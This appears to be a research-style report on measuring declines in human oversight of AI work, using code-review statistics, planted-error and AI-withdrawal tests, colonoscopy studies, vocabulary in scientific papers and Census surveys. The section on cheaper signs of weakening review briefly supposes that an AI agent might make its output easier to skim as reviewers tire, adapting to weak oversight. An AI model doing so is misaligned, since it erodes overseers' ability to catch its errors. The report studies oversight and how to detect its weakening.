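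In both periods, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their 2024 rate for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. The human review rate therefore did not reflect the fall in comments. A separate group of 42 accounts submitted very large numbers of changes, mostly with automation tools. Human review of their work fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to around 40% when the researchers compared only projects active throughout.

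Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that the code is cleaner. The rate would also halve if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on changes twice as long. Because a year and a half separates the baseline from the later quarters, the study can show that the rate fell but not when it began to fall. Bodkin and colleagues, who use these data to argue for a new kind of audit, call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention and say that such measures don't prove how well people understand the code.

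Both studies show that work done without AI can be a poor comparison group for work done with it. At He's company, AI-written changes were about as likely to receive human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. In the GitHub data, comments fell sharply even on changes with no detected AI use. Some of those changes probably involved undetected AI, but reviewers also have limited time, and a large increase in AI-written code leaves less of it for other work. An evaluator who compared AI work with non-AI work could therefore miss most of the decline, a problem that a baseline from before AI avoids.

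### Large samples and short records

Sampling error is tiny in records of this size. Sharma's 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so chance would typically move the rate by about 3% of its value. At He's company, with roughly 7,000 changes a month, chance would move the share with human review by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with the observed fall of 21 points.

But a larger sample reduces only the noise that comes from sampling. Suppose a product's interruption rate has a sampling error of 0.04 percentage points, while changes in its users and their tasks move the rate by about 1 point from month to month. The combined noise is √(0.04² + 1²), or almost exactly 1 point, so having ten times as many users would make no practical difference.

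The records are also short. He's record covers 28 months, and the growth in turn length that Anthropic reported took place over little more than three. A few months of data cannot show how users behave over a normal year or how slowly their habits drift, so nobody can yet estimate the noise and its autocorrelation well.

New models and settings add level shifts. Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, during the study by He and colleagues. They tried to estimate each model's effect on output, then repeated the calculation with an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they could not separate the effects of the models from those of the company's growing use of AI. By the arithmetic for a single shift, allowing for three evenly spaced ones would also make the wait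 to detect a trend about 2.5 times as long.

AI companies could reduce this problem by running the old and new versions side by side, as Weatherhead and colleagues recommend for scientific instruments. When a company changes a default setting, it could keep the old one for a random group of users for a month and measure the difference.

Companies also define terms differently. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a mode in which a classifier decides whether an agent's action needs the user's attention. In about 7% of chats in this mode, the software stops at least once to ask the user, which Cursor calls an "interruption". In Anthropic's study, an interruption means that the user stops the software. Greater automation would tend to reduce Cursor's kind of interruption, but in Claude Code it is associated with more interruptions by users. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines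 a turn as a run of activity between human inputs. If an approval counts as an input, switching on automatic approval would lengthen turns even if the agent did the same work.

Companies decide who can see the logs and how long to keep them. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other developers could apply the same scale to their own products, but outsiders cannot check the original conversations. The data in the study by He are also confidential. Bodkin's data came from public records, but programmers on open-source projects may hide their use of AI.

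Outside reviewers can find problems in a company's account of itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its staff have. They could check old ratings and make sure that a series continued when its results became embarrassing.

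Even complete access to the logs would not show how carefully people read the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His approvals could look the same in a log as those of someone who read every line. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore use logs mainly to decide where to look more closely. Auditors would then choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI.

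If a quarter of all work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. But finding one failure doesn't show a decline, because even before AI, some people probably approved work they didn't understand. To detect a change, auditors would have to repeat the audits and compare the failure rates.

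## Controlled tests of people who supervise or rely on AI

Logs can't show how carefully people read what they approve, so this has to be tested. A planted-error test measures human oversight by inserting known errors into reviewers' real work and calculating the share they catch. A withdrawal test measures dependence on AI by taking the AI away and seeing how people work without it.

Both can reveal a decline that barely moves the approval rate. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. Reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones and approve everything else, so they approve 920 changes, including 20 faulty ones. If their catch rate falls to 70%, they approve 930 changes, including 30 faulty ones. They now let through 50% more faults, but the approval rate rises only from 92% to 93%, and a slightly better AI would have the same effect on it. Approval rates also don't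 show dependence. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary may approve the right changes for years, and nobody will learn how well she can review without the summary until it is unavailable.

### Planting errors in live approvals

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes planted-error tests for banks as part of a scheme that classifies AI agents by how much they do on their own. In one class, a person approves every material action. A loan agent in this class might check an applicant's credit and income, but pause before writing anything to the bank's systems. To place an agent in this class, the scheme requires records showing that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject proposals, because an approval step alone isn't sufficient proof. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent moves up to the next class,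 for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard.

They suggest that banks could periodically insert incorrect proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. The software would intercept these proposals before they took effect, so a missed error would do no harm. For the loan agent, an incorrect proposal might be a test application whose income doesn't match the payslip.

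*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends the same kind of test and suggests that a person who misses an error could be given a break, different duties or retraining. An employer that did this would have to record who was retrained and when, because retraining would change the catch rate the employer was trying to track.

Employers would also have to decide whether to leave their automated reviewers running during the test. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing about 84% of changes by the end, so it might catch a planted error before any person saw it. A test with the automated reviewer on measures how well the company as a whole catches errors. Turning it off would show how well people catch errors themselves, an ability that could decline for years while the company's overall rate held steady.

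### Cheaper signs of weakening review

Planting realistic errors takes work, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also lists signs that software could log continuously. Review time might fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers might disagree with the agent less often over time. They might stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The agent's output might become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

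These are proposals in a position paper, not measured results. Some draw on research into older kinds of automation, but the paper presents the ideas about information requests and the agent's writing style as new. Each sign could also have a harmless cause, such as reviewers getting faster with practice.

Planted errors could show which easy-to-collect signs, such as shorter review times, are reliable. If review time halves and reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors, they have become more efficient, but if the catch rate falls too, the shorter reviews were a real warning. An employer that tracked both the signs and the catch rate for a year or two could learn which signs followed the catch rate in its own work, and might then need fewer planted errors.

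The paper warns that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer who knows the software is timing her can leave the page open while she does something else.

### What experiments have found so far

Some medical experiments resemble planted-error tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In experiments with medical images, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy, so such training may not be enough to restore oversight.

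Merely expecting help may also reduce vigilance. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. They also cite a study in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI marked possible growths.

These experiments show that AI can make people worse at noticing errors or disease, at least in the conditions tested. They don't show whether the problem grows with use. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people comparable tests again after months of approving an AI's work. Users of AI agents describe "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve, but their accounts don't measure what share of errors they catch.

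### How many errors would a test need?

An employer needs about 390 planted errors in each of two periods to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% at the 5% significance level.

Each planted error is either caught or missed. If reviewers catch a share p of them, the variance of a single result is p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.21 at 70%. With n errors in each period, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is √(0.37 / n). For 90% power, the true difference has to be about 3.24 times its standard error. This is the 3.3 in Weatherhead's formula with less rounding. Setting 0.10 equal to 3.24 × √(0.37 / n) gives

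n = 3.24² × 0.37 / 0.10² ≈ 390

With 100 planted errors in each period, the chance of detecting the same fall would be about 37%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would require about 1,460 errors in each period, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number required.

In the example of the 1,000 changes, the approval rate rose from 92% to 93%. Detecting that rise with the same power would take about 14,600 reviews in each period, far more than 390.

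The calculation assumes that each result is independent, but some reviewers are better than others. If different people review the work in the second period, the catch rate can change because the staff have changed. If each reviewer receives 20 planted errors and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is 0.05, the number needed nearly doubles, to about 760. Testing the same people both times avoids much of this problem, but it leaves out those who have joined or left. New staff who learned the job with AI may be the ones who most need testing.

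A large company could easily hide 390 planted errors in a year's changes. At He's company, which handled roughly 7,000 changes a month, that would mean one planted error in every 215 changes. A team that reviews 2,000 changes a year would need to plant an error in about one in five, and reviewers who met errors that often would probably start looking harder than usual. If that team planted only 50 a year, it could reliably detect only a very large fall, from 80% to about 50%.

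### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence from withdrawal tests comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience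 on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of procedures on days without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, but these are rare, and the margin of error was about half the rate.

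Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at about the same time. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's introduction. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

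The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

The age difference the study recorded looks too small to explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Other differences are harder to rule out, because the reason for the procedure was unknown for 37% of patients.

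The days with AI give another reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months before. In an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, a gain of that size would have lifted the rate to about 34%. Whatever lowered detection may therefore have affected the AI days as well. The doctors may have been less attentive, but a change in patients or workload would explain the results equally well.

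### Did the result hold up in Norway?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The Polish study used a different measure, so it makes more sense to compare the changes along each row of the table than the levels between countries.

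| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. That makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using the software, and removing a tool has little effect on people who never came to rely on it.

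Less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, so they are a better test of dependence, but they were still learning. Their procedures in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

In the Polish study, doctors were still using the AI on other days, while in the Norwegian study it had been withdrawn permanently. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the effect may disappear once people stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of attention that they could have recovered. That would be good news for a hospital giving up AI permanently, but less helpful to one whose system fails for an afternoon, because its doctors would have no time to readjust. A withdrawal test should therefore measure performance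 on the first day without AI and again some weeks later.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. That study has the same weakness as the Norwegian study of trainees, since doctors can improve a good deal in three years.

Reviewers of this research are cautious. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent, and Sánchez concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI would be. That seems right. The Polish result justifies further tests, but it doesn't support treating 6 points in three months as a rate of decline. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between working with and without AI in a random order.

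If the Polish result is real, it also complicates trials that compare AI-assisted colonoscopy with doctors working unaided, since some of those doctors may use AI on other days. In Poland, such a comparison would show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but AI would look helpful because the same doctors' unaided rate had dropped from the 28.4% they managed before AI arrived.

### When nobody wants to be the comparison group

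Withdrawal tests also need people who are willing to work without AI. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. As before, developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

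METR (2026) said that data from the second trial had become an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds people up. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

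The results from the tasks that remained were inconclusive. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers were withholding the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. For example, if 100 tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30, the overall saving is 31%. If developers submit only the 70, the trial will find a saving of 10%.

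METR measured speed rather than oversight or skill, but the same problem would distort a test of AI dependence. For example, a company might have 100 developers, 10 of whom can't do their jobs adequately without AI. If all 100 agree to a withdrawal test, it will show that 10% are dependent. If 40 are dependent three years later but 35 of them refuse to take part, the test will show 5 dependent developers among the remaining 65, or about 8%, when the true share is 40%.

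Anyone running such tests should publish the number of refusals alongside the results, but it can't replace them. A developer may refuse because working without AI is tedious, even if she is still good at it. METR also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the two trials, which it says probably contributed to the refusals. A rise in refusals from one trial to the next could therefore reflect the pay cut, growing dependence, or both.

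METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part. It is also considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. It could also assign each developer to work either with AI or without it throughout, but it expects that more people would then refuse to take part and that it would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

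In the Polish centres, the schedule decided when the AI was on, so doctors couldn't reserve it for the procedures where they most wanted help. An employer could similarly schedule occasional AI-free days. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular practice without AI to preserve skills, and the results of that practice could also serve as a withdrawal test. But an employer that starts only after its staff have used AI for years won't know how well they worked before. That baseline is easiest to measure before the AI is introduced, when people do all their work without it anyway.

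### From noticing to acting

A reviewer who notices an error may still approve it to meet a quota or a release date. Laboratory tests usually remove these pressures, so they can overestimate how many errors reviewers would stop in practice. Planting errors in live work keeps the pressures, but when an error gets through, researchers can't tell from the record whether the reviewer overlooked it or let it pass.

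Researchers could separate these by showing reviewers a similar set of errors later, in private and with no penalty for slowing things down. If reviewers caught 90% in private but only 60% at work, the employer would have more reason to change its targets than to retrain them. The gap would show only that something was stopping them from acting, and somebody would still have to ask them what it was.

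The results also apply only to the people and tasks tested. Employers that volunteer for planted-error tests probably care more about oversight than those that don't, so their average catch rate could hold steady while oversight weakened elsewhere. Testing a bank's loan reviewers shows little about how well ministers question AI-written advice, or whether voters can tell when a government has stopped checking it. Researchers can't plant 390 errors in a national election, so to measure changes across a whole society they need records that cover many more people, even if those records measure oversight less directly.

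## Surveys, official statistics and published text

Scientific papers are one such record. PubMed, an index of biomedical research, adds about 1.5 million of them a year and goes back long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so researchers can compare new papers with ones that people wrote before AI could help.

### Excess words in biomedical papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it, and compared the 2024 share with the share they would have expected without AI.

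They estimated a word's expected share by drawing a line through its shares in 2021 and 2022 and extending it to 2024. They left out 2023 because AI might already have affected it. For example, if a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.1% in 2022, they would expect 4.3% in 2024. The study's first version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), adds that if a word had become less common, they assumed its share would stay at the 2022 level. This rule makes any excess smaller.

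In 2024, "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, and "delves" was 28 times as common as expected.

A search through more than 26,000 words will always find some that rose by chance. To learn how large such rises normally are, Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point, so the excess for "potential" was at least five times as large as any in those seven years. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, fewer than the 454 found in 2024. Pandemic words mostly named research subjects, while nearly all the 2024 words were style words, mainly verbs and adjectives. The two causes left different patterns in the vocabulary, just as carbon dioxide and the sun leave different patterns of temperature change in the atmosphere.

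This is a real case of an AI-driven change emerging from noise. The researchers measured the noise in years when the cause was absent, much as climate scientists measure it with a control run.

They also estimated how many abstracts AI had helped to write. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of 10 common words, the difference was 13.4 points. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share was probably higher, because AI can process an abstract without adding any of these words. The first version of the study, which used data only to June 2024, gave a minimum of 10%.

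The two-year baseline is short, which makes projections from it noisy. For a word that was becoming more common, extending a line through two yearly values by two years gives an error 3.6 times the yearly noise. Fitting the line to the five years from 2018 to 2022 would reduce that to about 1.3 times. Repeating the calculation on earlier years partly makes up for the short baseline, because those results contain the same kind of error.

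### How far AI writing had spread by 2025

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used the longer baseline and the full text of about 1.2 million open-access papers. They also improved the lower bound. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so add nothing to it. To allow for them, the researchers used

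share of papers using AI ≥ (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

For "these", this gives 0.17 / 0.67, or a minimum of 25%. They then looked for a set of marker words large enough that almost every AI-assisted text would contain at least one, which should bring the minimum close to the true share.

By this method, the share of papers with signs of AI writing was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. The estimates began rising in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. A paper counts if AI affected any part of it, so longer papers are more likely to count. In passages of equal length, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods.

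Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the human word frequencies were built into the simulation, so it didn't test whether the 2018–2022 trend line still describes how people would write without AI. Some people may have started copying AI's style while others avoid words that now look suspicious, and the researchers don't know which effect is stronger. They take some reassurance from a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help them write.

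The baseline will also become less certain the further it is extended. Even if human habits kept following a linear trend, the error in a five-year baseline would be about 1.6 times the yearly noise when extended to 2025 and 3.2 times when extended to 2030.

Words typical of AI in a paper show that its authors used AI, but not whether they needed it or checked what it wrote. Estimated AI use in 2025 was 72% in countries where most people aren't native English speakers and 37% in countries where most are. A Korean scientist who asks AI to polish her English may have written papers without it for years.

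Kobak and colleagues could choose their marker words after the change had begun because the old abstracts still existed. Most attempts to measure oversight will lack this advantage. For example, researchers cannot measure how many planted errors a team's code reviews would have caught in 2019.

### A survey question that changed

A change in method can alter a figure as much as a change in behaviour. The first method gave a figure of at least 13.5% for AI use in 2024 abstracts, while the second gave 31% for a somewhat different set of papers. Comparing the first figure with the second method's 53% for 2025 would suggest that AI use had roughly quadrupled in a year, but the second method's own figures show a rise of about 70%.

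The main official measure of AI use by American businesses has the same problem. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. From September 2023 the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting.

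| Date | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |

The first three figures come from Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organisation. The last is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

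A trend fitted to the whole table would be badly misleading. Between September and November 2025 the figure rose by 7.3 points, equivalent to 44 points a year. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that use had been rising by 4.4 points a year under the old wording, which would have added about 0.7 points in two months. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) also attributes the jump to the change in the question rather than to a surge in use.

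A significance test would not have caught the mistake. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the survey received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. In a simple random sample of that size, chance would typically move the national figure by about 0.3 percentage points. The weighting makes the real error somewhat larger, but a 7-point jump would still look like overwhelming evidence of a trend.

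Adoption did speed up before the wording changed. Poleg dates the acceleration to around August 2024, but calls the date exploratory because he derived it from the data instead of setting it in advance. Goldschlag dates it to the beginning of 2025. He found that firms' expectations had started to rise six months earlier, in August 2024, so asking firms about their plans gave some warning.

### Did the old and new questions overlap?

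A government shutdown interrupted the survey, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) shows no data for 6 October to 16 November 2025. The series for the old question ends before this gap, and the series for the new question begins after it. If the Bureau had asked both questions together for a few months, it could have measured the jump directly.

The old question has two partial substitutes. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) has a supplement on AI use in 15 business functions, including producing goods and providing services. But the supplement covers the previous six months, whereas the old question covered two weeks.

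The other substitute is to compare the answers that the same firms gave to the old and new questions. Each firm stays in the sample for a year and is surveyed every 12 weeks. The schedule implies that all the firms in the sample that began in July 2025 had been asked the old question by early October. They were then asked the new one 12 weeks later, or 24 weeks later if the shutdown delayed it. The comparison would require the individual responses. Only about one firm in ten responds, though, and those that answered both times might not be typical.

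Without an overlap between the old and new questions, multiplying the old figures by a single conversion factor can mislead, because the jump varied by sector. Nationally, the new figure was about 1.7 times the old one, but Allen found that the jump ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. Multiplying by 1.7 would put professional services at about 39%, when the new question gave 33%, and manufacturing at about 8%, when it gave 12%.

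A factor borrowed from another survey would have been less accurate. European firms were about five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as to use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied this ratio to American firms and projected that 34% used AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Census Bureau asked American firms late that year, 17% said they did. Part of the difference may be because the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which could remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

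Figures for single sectors are also noisy, with standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points according to Goldschlag. If the standard error is 2 points, two readings must differ by about 5.5 points for the change to be significant. The Census Bureau reported no significant change in the information or finance sectors between December 2025 and May 2026, but AI use in either could have grown by several points without the survey detecting it.

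Even a perfect series would measure only how common AI is, and the result would depend on what was counted. Allen cites three surveys from late 2025, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI. A single large employer adopting AI could raise the last figure substantially while hardly changing the first.

### Young workers and a noisier signal

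AI's effect on jobs is harder to isolate than its effect on vocabulary. Hardly anything besides AI would make thousands of scientists write "delves", but many things affect whether firms hire graduates.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed jobs. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers.

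The researchers say the gap has widened steadily as they have added data. *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* (Thompson, 2025) reported an initial estimate of a 13% decline, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 16% in November 2025. These headline figures come from successive versions of the study and don't form a consistent series.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline instead. This is hard to rule out because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. AI chatbots can't explain any part of the decline that came before the end of that year.

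Remote work is another possible cause. People can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, so a change in how firms hire and train remote staff could look like an effect of AI. In the November 2025 version, the result held when the researchers left out technology firms and occupations suited to remote work. They also controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm. These checks weaken the rival explanations, though interest rates could still affect junior and senior jobs in the same firm differently.

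Part of the measured gap may also come from growth in the comparison group. If 100 young workers are in exposed jobs and 100 are in other jobs, and 10 move from the first group to the second, employment becomes 90 and 110. Exposed employment is then 18% below that of the comparison group, although it has fallen by only 10% and nobody is out of work. A large gap can therefore appear while graduate unemployment stays steady.

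A report that unemployment hasn't risen is informative only if the data could have shown a rise. Suppose a monthly survey includes 1,000 young people in the labour force and 6% of them are unemployed. The rate would have to reach almost 10% for the survey to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from one month to the same month a year later. If three of the 10 workers who lost exposed jobs in the example had stayed unemployed, the rate would have risen by only about 1.5 percentage points, which the survey would probably miss. Averaging 12 months would help, but it wouldn't remove the effects of interest rates or a recession.

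Employers also report little effect from AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), only 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because the survey counts a firm with five employees the same as one with 50,000, and a manager who hires fewer graduates may not think of that as a reduction caused by AI.

If the gap comes from AI, it could weaken oversight later, because people often learn to judge work by doing it in a junior post. Payroll records might then show a lack of trainees years before anyone noticed a shortage of experienced reviewers, though they would not show how well the remaining reviewers did their job.

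### Looking for records of oversight itself

The Census questionnaire covers delegation in some detail. Firms report whether AI performed tasks that employees used to do, whether the number of tasks was small, moderate or large, and whether they trained staff to use AI. The questionnaire has no questions about whether anyone checks the AI's work, how often staff reject it, or whether customers can appeal against an automated decision. The two other surveys Allen describes also focus on how many people use AI and how often.

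According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the Bureau plans to add three AI questions to its regular survey, covering generative AI use and its effects on total staff and new staff. The Bureau is also considering other AI topics for later versions. It could ask firms whether they could keep up their normal work for two weeks without AI, and whether they expect to reduce human checking in the next six months. The answers would have the weaknesses of self-reports, but they would provide a national series, which these surveys now lack. In sectors such as retail, where only about 14% of firms use AI, most firms could still provide a baseline from before adoption.

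Some public records are closer to a planted-error test. When AI invents a reference and the author fails to notice, the mistake stays in the published paper, where anyone can find it. Holzwarth and colleagues cite several studies of invented references, including an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. They take the increase in invented references as a sign that scientists sometimes fail to check what AI writes. Researchers can get a baseline by checking the references in old papers the same way.

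As with override rates, a change in the AI can hide a change in checking. Suppose AI drafts half of all reference lists and invents one reference in 50, and authors miss 10% of the invented ones. One published reference in 1,000 will then be false. If a better AI invents only one in 100 but authors miss 20% of them, the rate will be the same.

Appeals against official decisions could also provide a long record, because many agencies handled them before adopting AI. But the number of successful appeals can stay the same while both the decisions and the review of them get worse. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 4,000 of 100,000 applications a year, 1,000 of those people appeal, and 80% of them win, giving 800 reversals. If officials start approving the AI's refusals without reading them, wrong refusals might double to 8,000 and appeals to 2,000. If appeal reviewers also start deferring to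 the AI, so that only 40% of appeals succeed, there will still be 800 reversals.

To avoid this, the agency could have independent experts decide a random sample of old and new cases again, without telling them the date or the original decision. It would need about 735 cases from each period to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 4% to 8%. If the files for newer cases also recorded the AI's recommendations, the experts could calculate the share of its mistakes that officials had corrected. The agency could start such an audit years after adopting AI, provided it had kept the old files.

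## Worked estimates of when a decline in oversight could be detected

Nobody has published a rate of decline for human oversight or a measure of how much it fluctuates, so every input to the calculations below is an assumption. The results show how the time needed to detect a decline depends on those inputs, but they are not forecasts.

### A planted-error test every quarter

Suppose an employer hides 100 known errors in its reviewers' work each quarter, and the reviewers start by catching 80% of them. Chance alone gives each quarterly result a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Suppose also that the true catch rate falls by 2 points a year.

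The formula that Weatherhead and colleagues published is for monthly data. For m measurements a year it becomes

n = [3.3 × √(12/m) × (noise / trend) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here n is the number of years that gives a 90% chance of detecting the trend, and φ is the autocorrelation between neighbouring measurements. The extra term, √(12/m), allows for the smaller number of readings, and equals 1.73 for quarterly tests. If one quarter's noise doesn't help predict the next quarter's, φ is 0 and

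n = (3.3 × 1.73 × 4/2)^(2/3) ≈ 5.1 years

By then the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, so reviewers miss 50% more errors than at the start. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Years from start of decline to detection | Fall in catch rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 10 points |
| Autocorrelation of 0.3 between quarters | 6.2 | 12 points |
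| Level shift halfway through the record | 8.1 | 16 points |
| Sixteen times as many tests | 2.0 | 4 points |
| Decline of 8 points a year | 2.0 | 16 points |
| Testing starts three years late | 8.1 | 16 points |

The level shift could be a new version of the AI whose errors are harder to spot.

A late start delays detection as much as a level shift in the middle of the record does, and it also hides part of the decline. An employer that starts measuring three years late will record a starting rate of about 74%. When it detects the trend, its data will show a fall of 10 percentage points, although the true fall is 16.

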